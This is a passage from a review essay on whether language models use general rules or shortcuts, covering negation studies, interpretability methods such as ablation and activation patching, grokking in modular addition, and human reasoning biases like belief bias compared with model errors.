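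The two groups disagree about why the reaction isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut in the later layers. Yoon and colleagues blame the negation mechanism itself, which can be too weak or can promote the answer it should exclude. Yoon and colleagues tested this on questions where Gemma repeated its answer. Gemma still repeated 95% of the answers after they removed what five heads retrieved from words like "Spain", but only 59% after they doubled the effect of "not" on the 256 neurons. Strengthening the reaction helped much more than weakening the retrieval, although five heads are far fewer than the whole layers that Zhou and colleagues disabled.

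Doubling the neurons' reaction worked mainly by suppression, making the original answer much less probable and the alternative slightly less probable. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' view that models process "not" mainly through construction, but the two studies used different tasks. "Gas" has a natural opposite, "solid", that a model can construct, while "Madrid" has none.

Neither explanation accounts for all the failures. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong after ablation, and Gemma still repeated 58% of the answers after both of the changes that Yoon and colleagues made. The link with confidence also remains unexplained. If models repeat confident answers because they retrieve them more strongly, the retrieving heads should give more support to the answers that get repeated. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this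 in the four models they examined.

Both explanations are forms of coexistence, since in each a response to "not" competes with a strong association. They differ over how well that response works. Zhou and colleagues describe a capable mechanism that the shortcut overrides. Yoon and colleagues consider the mechanism itself limited, which fits better with the accuracy of below 70% without the late attention layers.

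### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negation can affect how accurately models answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably" and "might". One item says that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is probable that Savir will be there. The researchers negated such questions either with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that") or with the word "not" ("Is it not correct that"), and counted the same answer as right for both. Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid".

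The strongest models had some of the largest drops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%. But English speakers usually take "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" as a request for agreement, as they do with "Isn't it true that". Someone who accepts the inference would say yes, but the answer scored as correct is no. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest that it confuses the models.

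Sonnet's low score with "not" seems to come from following ordinary usage over the literal wording, rather than from confusion. Every answer was yes or no, so if the questions are read as invitations to agree, the right answers are reversed and Sonnet's score rises from 17.5% to 82.5%, slightly better than its score with "incorrect". Four small models did slightly better with "not" than with "incorrect", but their scores on both forms were too low to suggest that they understood "not".

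### "Should" and "should not"

Scoring causes a similar problem in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which gave 16 models an ethical dilemma and a proposal and asked whether they agreed with the proposal. In one dilemma, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter could easily rob a store. The proposal was either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The study counted disagreement with the second as endorsing the robbery.

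Across 14 dilemmas, four small open models agreed with "should" statements 24% of the time and with "should not" statements 23% of the time. Disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsing the action, so their endorsement rose from 24% to 77% when "not" was added. A model that ignored "not" would produce this pattern, but so would one that tended to answer "disagree" regardless of the statement.

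Many of the answers scored as endorsing the action didn't endorse it. Human coders read 198 responses, including 102 with that score, and rejected the score for 39 of them. In 25 of those 39, the model's own reasoning opposed the action. The prompt didn't explain what agreeing or disagreeing meant, so some models may have written "disagree" to express disapproval of robbery. The models also had to answer before giving their reasons. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less than half as sensitive to the wording as the version that doesn't reason first.

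These results concern opinions about what someone else should do. Elkins and Chun didn't test whether models obey instructions that contain "not".

### When the prompt defines "not"

One way to avoid these ambiguities is to tell the model exactly how to interpret "not". Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not What You Meant*, using rules whose consequences depend on the interpretation. Suppose an alarm is on if a sensor is not on, and the sensor is on if the alarm is not on. Either could be on without the other. Logicians have several standard ways to answer whether the alarm is on:

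- **Credulous:** yes, because it is on in at least one consistent situation.
- **Skeptical:** no, because it isn't on in all of them.
- **Well-founded:** undetermined, because each depends on the other and nothing settles which is on.
- **Negation as failure:** something is not on if an attempt to prove that it is on fails. Here the attempt goes around in a circle and never ends.

The study used 120 sets of rules, most of them longer than this one. Programs worked out the right answer under each interpretation. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every question right. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the interpretation.

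Two of the open models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, scored about 80% when all four interpretations gave the same answer but 30–52% when the interpretations differed. All three open models also changed their answers in more than half of cases when the same rules came in a different order. Sonnet changed its answer in 1% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

The open models mostly had trouble working out the consequences of the rules rather than reading them. When they only had to translate the rules into a logic program for a solver to run, accuracy on one interpretation rose from 59% to 95% for the best model and by 25 to 27 percentage points for the others. DeepSeek-R1 also often failed to choose the answer it had reached. When the right answer was "undetermined", its reasoning reached that conclusion about 80% of the time, but it picked the matching option only 26% of the time.

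Sonnet 5 scored perfectly on the puzzles but repeated 40% of its answers on Yoon and colleagues' questions. A model with no general grasp of "not" could hardly apply four definitions of it without error, so those repetitions can't mean that Sonnet 5 lacks one. Unlike the question about Spain, the puzzles define "not", each has a single right answer, and no familiar fact like "Madrid" competes with the reasoning. These differences could explain the gap. Because the rules were artificial and the main test used puzzles of one fixed complexity, even a perfect score doesn't show how well the two models would handle longer rules or real legal texts.

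## Shortcuts and general rules inside the same network

Researchers can test whether a network contains a general rule, a shortcut or both by reading information out of it, disabling parts of it, or copying an internal state from its processing of one input into its processing of another. Each of these methods can give misleading results when used alone.

### Reading, disabling and swapping

A probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the network represents. To check for this, researchers also train the probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, it can memorize its examples, and its success on the real labels is weak evidence about what the network represents.

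Even a sound probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that training suppresses features a network doesn't use for its task, but often leaves them partly readable. A probe can therefore find information that no longer affects any of the network's answers.

Ablation is a more direct test of whether a network uses information. Researchers set part of the network to zero or to its average value, then check which abilities get worse. But a network can sometimes compensate for the damage. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) describes an experiment that removed grammatical information from BERT's early layers, but later layers recovered it. BERT had probably also stored the information in a form that the removal method couldn't detect. An ablation with no effect is therefore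 weak evidence that the network wasn't using the information.

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy an internal state from one run into the other. If they suspect the network follows a specific rule, they can predict how each copied state should change the answer.

### A general rule for "not" in BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used swaps to look for a simple rule. They created MoNLI, the test on which InstructGPT did worse than guessing. Each premise in MoNLI differs from its hypothesis in one noun. The rule is to work out which noun is more general, then reverse the verdict if the sentences contain "not". For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers".

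After training on SNLI, BERT correctly answered 94.4% of the items without "not" and 2.2% of those with it. It evidently compared the nouns correctly but ignored the negation. Only 38 pairs in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, so the training did little to discourage this. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, hardly changed the results.

Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated items and tested it on others with different nouns, so it had to apply the reversal to "dog" and "building" after learning it from words like "instrument" and "food". It scored 90.0%, and its accuracy on SNLI barely fell. A version of BERT without pretraining scored only 62.3%, so the knowledge of which nouns are more general probably came from pretraining.

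For example, the correct label for the pair about plants and flowers is entailment. Researchers could copy in a state from another entailment pair, "The boy has a pug" and "The boy has a dog". If the state holds only the final answer, the label should stay the same. But if it holds the relation between the nouns, the network should now treat the first pair as going from specific to general. That inference fails with "not" in the sentence, so the label should change to neutral.

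The researchers found that probes could read the relation between the nouns at 34 of the 36 places they examined, so this hardly narrowed down where BERT used it. They chose one promising place, the hypothesis's noun in the third layer, and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every pairing of MoNLI's 2,678 items. They then searched for groups of items in which every swap had the effect that the rule predicts. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. If swaps changed the answers at random, even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely.

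This is good evidence that BERT used a general relation between nouns, at least for some items. But the largest group covers less than 4% of the dataset, and the four groups could reflect four local versions of the rule. A single wrong swap was enough to keep an item out of a group, though, so the rule could extend further than the researchers were able to show.

### Modular addition and memorized answers

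The clearest case of a general rule forming alongside a cruder method comes from networks trained on a single task. One such task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to do modular addition with 113 numbers, using 30% of all possible sums. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. Thousands of epochs later, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

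The finished network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. It gives each candidate answer c to the sum a + b a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five values of k, called frequencies. A 12-hour clock makes the idea easier to follow. For 10 + 3 with k = 1, the right answer, 1, scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbor 2 scores almost as much, cos 30° = 0.87. With k = 5, the right answer again scores 1 and its neighbor scores −0.87. The two frequencies together give the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbor 0.

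When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance, whereas removing everything else cut the error by 70%. They applied similar tests to earlier stages of training and found three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Answers to new sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Poor | Memorized answers only |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still poor | The general method grows while memorized answers remain |
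| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Improve to nearly 100% | The memorized answers fade |

By epoch 9,000, the network had already formed most of the general method, but someone who saw only its answers would conclude that it had just memorized the training sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general method as "heavily hampered" at this stage by noise from the memorized answers. The researchers could detect the method this early only because they knew what the finished version looked like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, notes that researchers usually construct measures for such early detection this way.

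Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why training favors the general method over memorization. Training penalizes large weights, and the general method can produce confident answers with smaller weights than memorization needs. This advantage grows with the training set, because each new example has to be memorized separately, whereas the general method already covers it. Below a critical training-set size, memorization should therefore need smaller weights than the general method.

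This account predicted two effects that nobody had reported. A network that had learned the general method went back to memorizing when the researchers continued its training on a much smaller set. Another network, trained on a set near the critical size, settled at 83% accuracy on new sums. Varma and colleagues attribute that score to a lasting mixture of memorization and the general method, which suggests that the two can coexist without the general method eventually taking over.

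Beckmann and Queloz describe grokking as a move from rote memorization to principled understanding. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, show that networks can learn different principles. A network with a slightly different design also placed numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. This "pizza" method fails when the points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then at the center whatever the answer is. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, but the network combined several to cover the cases where a single circle fails. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

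The pizza network also shows that a network can contain readable information it barely uses. Besides the three main circles, its representations of the numbers contained three others that were just as visible to the researchers but contributed little to its answers. The network was 99.7% accurate with only the main circles and 16.7% accurate with only the extra ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early in training to cover gaps in the main ones and later became unnecessary.

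These networks are a limited guide to language models because they are tiny and learn only one task. The memorized answers also aren't quite a shortcut, since a memorized sum doesn't help with other sums, while a shortcut such as word matching works on many new examples.

### A general rule built on a shortcut

BERT's behavior on HANS looks like grokking, because its accuracy on MNLI levels off early in fine-tuning and its accuracy on HANS rises much later. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested whether competing mechanisms explain this too. They removed different combinations of attention heads from a fine-tuned BERT to find smaller subnetworks that could reproduce its answers.

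Subnetworks with half of these parts removed scored within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely. On sentences like "If the artist slept, the actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks almost always followed the heuristics.

The same nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, whether or not it generalized, and also in BERT just before it began to generalize. If the competition account were right and a shortcut and a general rule were separate competitors, the subnetworks that generalized would have used different heads from those that didn't. Four of the nine heads linked words that occur in both sentences, as a word-matching shortcut would. Generalization came from additional heads that built on the output of these nine. The part of the network needed to match BERT's accuracy on HANS also grew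 during training, whereas the competition account predicts that it should shrink.

When Bhaskar and colleagues disabled heads from this group in the full model, its accuracy on HANS fell sharply. This complicates the coexistence hypothesis's prediction that disabling the shortcut should make shortcut-inconsistent items easier. Disabling late attention layers did help Llama 3.1 with "not", but disabling a shortcut can help only if the general rule doesn't need the disabled parts. On HANS the general rule may need them, because matching up the repeated words before comparing their roles is useful for seeing that "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer called the judge". So a model that gets worse when a shortcut is disabled may still have a general rule.

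### Many narrow rules in arithmetic

Arithmetic in ordinary language models works differently from modular addition in these tiny networks. To find the "bag of heuristics" in Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues first ran the model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output for a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network computed the result. Together, these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it got right.

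About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers could also use the narrow patterns a sum matched to predict which neurons it depended on. In Pythia-6.9B, another open model, disabling 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero.

The researchers repeated this test on copies of Pythia from different points in its training, to see whether the narrow rules had replaced an earlier method. The rules accumulated gradually, and disabling them had much the same effect at every stage. They found no sign of a competing method. But they began with the first copy that was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed a method that had already faded. The test could also miss a general method too weak to produce right answers by itself, like the half-formed one in modular addition.

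Other researchers have found wave-like features in how pretrained models add, similar to those in the clock networks. Nikankin and colleagues consider these features only part of the mechanism. They also note two limits of their study. They sorted neurons by patterns that people can recognize, so they may have missed regularities that people wouldn't think of. The models they studied process a number such as 226 as a single token, which rules out adding digit by digit as children learn to do. Models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

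### Why a model uses one feature and not another

In the grammar tasks, the ease of extracting each feature helped to predict how many counterexamples BERT needed before it dropped a shortcut. Lovering and colleagues also tested this on a small network that sorted sequences of ten numbers into two classes. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. The feature that determined the class varied, and one version was whether the first number equaled the last. Shortened to five numbers, typical training examples look like this:

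| Sequence | Contains a 2 | First equals last | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 2 11 12 7 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 7 4 11 12 5 | No | No | 0 |
| 7 2 11 12 5 | Yes | No | 0 |

If the training set has only sequences like the first two, both rules are always right. If 10 out of 1,000 sequences are like the third, the shortcut is still right 99% of the time, so replacing it would improve accuracy only slightly. How soon the network replaces it depends on how hard the better rule is to learn.

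By the researchers' measure of difficulty, detecting a 2 took about 400 bits and comparing the first and last numbers took about 398,000. The network kept making mistakes on sequences like the third even when they made up a large share of its training data. In another version, the class depended on whether the sequence contained a 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2. The network then made no errors once about 200 of its 200,000 training examples (0.1%) were counterexamples.

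The networks could learn either feature when it was the only one available. Lovering and colleagues conclude that an easy feature can keep a network from using a harder one, and that fine-tuning may not get the network to use a feature that is still hard to extract after pretraining.

Pretraining can change which features are easy. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface one. The models preferred the grammatical rule only after extensive pretraining. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) ran a similar test with solved examples in a prompt. On MNLI pairs, the original GPT-3 tended to follow surface features such as word overlap, while an instruction-tuned version tended to follow entailment, possibly because it had trained on similar tasks. Reinforcement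 learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, doesn't remove the preference for easy features, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023).

### Word overlap in current models' representations

Shared words still shape the internal representations of newer models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences in groups of three. For example, "The dog chased the cat" means much the same as "The cat fled from the dog", but shares more words with "The cat chased the dog". A layer passes the test if its representations of the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third.

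Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network and some in the second. Even models trained specifically to represent similarity of meaning did poorly when sentences differed only in an attribute or in who did what to whom, though they were nearly perfect when a name or another entity had changed.

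Errors were most common in the middle layers, where probes had the most trouble identifying the words. Shared wording could therefore still make the network represent two sentences as more similar, even after the exact words had become hard to recover. The researchers conclude that networks don't move steadily from wording to meaning from layer to layer.

These results don't show that the models answer by word overlap, because the distance between two representations combines all their differences, and a model may use only the few that mark subject and object. *What shapes feature representations?* found that easy features dominate such comparisons, so the comparisons can mislead when a network has learned several features.

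One experiment, by Rizwan and colleagues, did measure outputs. After they edited a fact stored in a model, its top answer changed for 56.6% of unrelated questions with similar wording and 49.3% of those with different wording. Similar wording made a change more likely, but the edit also changed many answers to questions without it.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) offers more direct evidence that shortcuts and general rules coexist. It identified a set of components that was necessary and sufficient for syllogisms written with symbols, such as "All A are B". The same mechanism worked for several forms of syllogism and in models of different sizes, but knowledge about the world interfered with it when ordinary words replaced the symbols. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines a similar confusion in models' representations.

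### What would count as evidence for replacement

Failing to find a general rule doesn't show that the network lacks one. Geiger and colleagues tested only one place thoroughly, and they point out that BERT could store the relation between nouns in different places for different sentences, or in only part of a state. A failed search is stronger evidence that the rule is absent if the same method finds the rule in a similar network known to have it. The fine-tuned BERT could provide this check for the version that ignored "not".

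To show that a shortcut replaces a general rule, researchers also need evidence that the shortcut is enough to explain the model's behavior. If they keep only the parts that carry out the shortcut, the model should give nearly the same answers as before, including the same mistakes. Disabling those parts should reduce its accuracy to chance, but that result alone doesn't prove replacement, because a general rule might depend on the same parts, as it did in BERT.

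Davies and colleagues propose a test that applies to both sides. Researchers change the model's internal representation of the property that should decide the answer, and separately change its representations of properties that shouldn't matter. In the doctor and actor example, if replacement is right, changing the representation of who paid whom will not affect the answer, but changing the representation of whether the words match will. The researchers would also have to confirm that later layers hadn't undone the change.

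Retraining can also help show whether a model has a rule it doesn't use or lacks the rule, as retraining on swapped sentences did for BERT. If the model doesn't improve on constructions missing from the added data, it is more likely to have a shortcut in place of the rule.

Of the cases above, arithmetic comes closest to meeting these standards. A small set of neurons was enough to produce the right answers, most of those neurons matched a narrow pattern, and disabling the relevant ones removed nearly all of the model's accuracy. But the researchers chose the components using sums that the model got right, so the same neurons are less certain to reproduce its mistakes.

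## Shortcuts in human reasoning and what shared errors show

People often answer by using a shortcut even when they have the concept that would give the right answer. Psychologists have found this with logical arguments, card puzzles and ordinary sentences. Language models make some of the same errors, which could mean that models and people reason in similar ways.

### Belief bias

An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that is obviously true.

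In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students whether conclusions like these followed. The table shows how often they said yes in three experiments.

| Argument | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
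| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. When the conclusions were unbelievable, the same students accepted far more valid arguments than invalid ones, so a researcher who tested only believable conclusions would have wrongly decided that the students had no grasp of validity. In the third experiment, students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even though the instructions stressed that they should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically.

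The same students often followed logic on one argument and belief on another. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 also accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected that one, 8 accepted the other. Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within each person. Response times support this. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) reports that the 157 people studied were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. The conflict wouldn't have slowed people who checked only whether the conclusion was believable.

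### The Wason selection task

In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, a consonant, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the rule?

The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The 4 can't break it, whatever is on the back. According to *Psychology Classics* (2012), about 45% of people choose A and 4, 35% choose only A, and 4% choose correctly.

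People do much better when the rule is familiar. The magazine Nautilus describes a 1982 experiment in which Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers checking that everyone drinking beer was over 21. Three quarters answered correctly. This suggests that most people understand what would break an "if" rule but don't apply that understanding to letters and numbers. However, someone who knows how bars work could give the right answer from experience, without reasoning about "if".

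Many of the errors come from matching bias, the tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions. Psychologists identified it by negating the rule, as Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. If the rule is that a card with an odd number does not have an uppercase letter on the other side, people still tend to choose the odd number and the uppercase letter. Those are the correct cards for the negated rule, so people do better on it by ignoring the "not".

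### "Good-enough" reading

Shortcuts also affect how people read. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, gave students sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", with a few extra words describing the baby. Readers at first assume Anna is dressing the baby. When they reach "spit", the baby turns out to be its subject, so Anna must have been dressing herself.

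Students read sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" and were asked whether Anna dressed the baby. They wrongly said yes 65.6% of the time, but only 12.5% of the time when the clauses were reversed, as in "The baby spit up on the bed while Anna dressed". So they knew what "Anna dressed" means but often failed to use that knowledge after a misleading start.

Another experiment used sentences like "As Harry chewed the steak fell to the floor". About 90% of the time, students correctly said that the steak fell, but 62% of the time they also said that Harry chewed it. They had apparently made the steak the subject of "fell" without removing it as the object of "chewed". They were as confident in these wrong answers as in the right ones. Some may have reasonably guessed that Harry was chewing the steak, but "dressed" doesn't allow such a guess, because without an object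 it means "dressed oneself". Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often settle for an interpretation that is "good enough". *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) used eye tracking to study these misreadings and attributed them to competition between two coexisting analyses of the sentence.

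"Anna dressed the baby" is also an unbroken run of words in the original sentence, so a model using the subsequence heuristic from HANS would make the same mistake. But the students made it by analyzing the grammar and failing to revise their analysis, whereas a model could make it without analyzing any grammar.

### The same problems for people and models

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024, first version 2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and models the same three kinds of problem. They wrote new problems because the models might have seen published ones in training. The five models, which included Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, are now old. In the first round, 625 people answered one problem of each kind. Another 360 did only one kind, a card puzzle, with a bonus for a right answer.

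- **Comparisons.** Given "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", people and models had to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Both did well, and whether the right answer was believable made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.
- **Syllogisms.** People and all five models were more accurate when logic agreed with belief. As in 1983, the main error was to accept believable conclusions that didn't follow. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model relied more on believability than on validity.
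- **Card puzzles.** A realistic rule was that passengers traveling outside the US must have shown a passport, and an arbitrary one was that cards with a plural word have a positive emotion. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so guessing would be right one time in six. People did no better than that overall. The slowest 15% did beat guessing, but only on realistic rules. All the models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although the difference was statistically clear for only three of them.

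Models resembled people in accuracy, and they were also less confident about the comparisons and syllogisms that people took longer to answer, even after the researchers controlled for content and for whether the answer was right.

On the card puzzles, however, people and models made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards mentioned in the rule, or both cards for the same half of the rule. Models made fewer of these errors but more often chose a card for which the "if" part was false. With a different scoring method, some of the models' errors looked more like people's.

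After seeing a few solved examples, Chinchilla went from heavily biased answers on the comparisons to nearly perfect ones, so it must have been able to follow the logic. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a single network can produce both intuitive and logical answers and learn from context which to favor, but they didn't examine the models' internals to check this.

### Replications on newer models

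*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* cites later studies that found similar effects in other kinds of logical inference. But the best models have nearly stopped making these errors on syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, the models scored 10.8 points higher when logic agreed with belief than when they conflicted.

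That average is poor evidence of belief bias. Half of the arguments used invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. "Invalid" was therefore the right answer to most items where logic and belief supposedly agreed, and the wrong answer to most items where they supposedly conflicted. Given the number of items of each kind, a model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, even if it had no beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap in the study at 46.9 points, accepted only 16% of the valid arguments.

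Four of the best models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, got about 99% of the arguments right and had gaps below two points. When logic and belief conflicted, they were right at least 97% of the time, compared with 27–48% for the students in 1983.

Familiar content still helps models with the card puzzle. Abe and colleagues compared norms, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. All nine models did 5 to 45 points better on the norms with every prompt tested. The table shows results for six of the models when the prompt had no solved examples.

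| Model | Norms | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasons first) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasons first) | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B (reasons first) | 98% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasons first) | 68% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 21% |

The best of these models far outperform people on puzzles with arbitrary rules, which fewer than 10% of people usually solve. Comparing these puzzles with ones about norms doesn't show why norms are easier. Blood and gloves are obviously connected, unlike an odd number and a letter, so familiarity could explain the advantage rather than anything special about norms.

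Some models also showed matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards that a rule mentions. When checking norms, gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could violate the second half of a plain "if" rule 55% of the time. The figure rose to 95%, much as it does for people, when adding "not" to that half meant that the rule mentioned the correct card. The three strongest models in the table chose the correct card every time, with or without "not".

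A model might avoid a famous human error only because it has read about it. When a description of someone fits a certain interest, people often judge that the person is more likely to have both that interest and a certain job than to have the job. This can't be true, because everyone with both has the job. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2024) reports that a model never made this error on 100 variants of the classic problem but made it 73% and 96% of the time on two less familiar versions. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the syllogism results, because the four best models gave the same answer to an argument in ordinary words and in invented ones at least 96% of the time.

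### Human patterns that models lack

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which either of two causes can produce an effect, and found that most of the models don't share people's biases about causes. If models simply took on human habits of thought from human text, we would expect them to share these biases too.

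For example, rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet, learning that it rained should make you less sure that the sprinkler was on, because the rain already explains the wet grass. Psychologists call this explaining away, and Dettki and colleagues measured it as:

P(sprinkler on | wet, no rain) − P(sprinkler on | wet, rain)

The students scored about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. Unlike most models, students also let one cause affect their estimate of the other when they knew nothing about the effect, although the instructions described the causes as independent. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt made both errors more common in models, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored their explaining away.

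The students' weak explaining away may not be an error. The researchers describe judgments with a formula that, if both causes are equally strong, is

P(wet) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ᵏ

Here k is the number of causes present, m is the strength of each, and b is the chance that something else wets the lawn. Suppose rain and the sprinkler are each 50% likely. If they always wet the lawn and nothing else can (m = 1, b = 0), the explaining-away score should be 0.5. If m = 0.7 and b = 0.3, it should be only 0.18. So a person who thinks that a neighbor's hose might have wet the lawn is right to explain away less. When the researchers fitted the formula, the students allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models did. The prompts didn't specify whether to consider such causes. But allowing for unmentioned causes can't explain why the students treated independent causes as related.

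People and models also interpret the word "if" differently. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one problem, nobody has mowed the lawn, and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". In more than 88% of such cases, people concluded that Paul didn't get the money, although he might have earned it some other way. In another problem, John isn't hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". In 57% of such cases, people concluded that there was pizza, because whether there is pizza doesn't depend on John's hunger.

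Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the strict logic of "if". Gemini gave the expected human answer to only 11% of problems like the one about the lawn and 3% of those like the one about pizza. It presumably answered that Mary's statement left the matter open, which is logically correct but was counted as wrong. Eight other models treated every "if" as "if and only if". One of them, Llama 3.3, therefore gave the expected answer to 97% of the first kind of problem but only 17% of the second. If Morosi and colleagues had tested only the first kind, Llama would have seemed to understand "if" as people do. The results did not clearly differ by language or by whether a model was built for reasoning.

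### The argument from shared errors

An argument that models have human concepts because they make human errors would need four premises:

1. People make a certain error, such as accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable.
2. The people who make it have the relevant concept, in this case validity.
3. Models make the same error in the same circumstances.
4. If two systems make the same errors in the same circumstances, the best explanation is that they have the same concepts.

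There is strong evidence of belief bias in people, but models vary. Chinchilla had a clear bias, while Gemini 2.5 Flash has almost none. Even if every model made the error, that wouldn't show that models have humanlike concepts, because similar errors don't require similar concepts.

One alternative is that models copy the errors from human text. Another is that people and models learn from the same statistics. Most of what people encounter and write is believable, so believability helps people judge claims and helps networks predict the next word. Lampinen and colleagues raise both possibilities and suggest varying the training data to find out which features produce the bias. Mukherjee and Chang propose that copied shortcuts should appear everywhere, while shortcuts that save effort should appear mainly when a problem is too demanding. That test isn't decisive, because people use shortcuts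 selectively, and a model that imitated people well would do the same.

A simple program that accepted every believable conclusion and rejected every unbelievable one would make the students' most common mistake without having any concept of validity, so the mistake proves little about whether a reasoner has that concept. The evidence that the students have it is that, unlike the program, they accepted many more valid than invalid arguments when the conclusions were unbelievable. Evidence that models have the concept must also come from what they get right.

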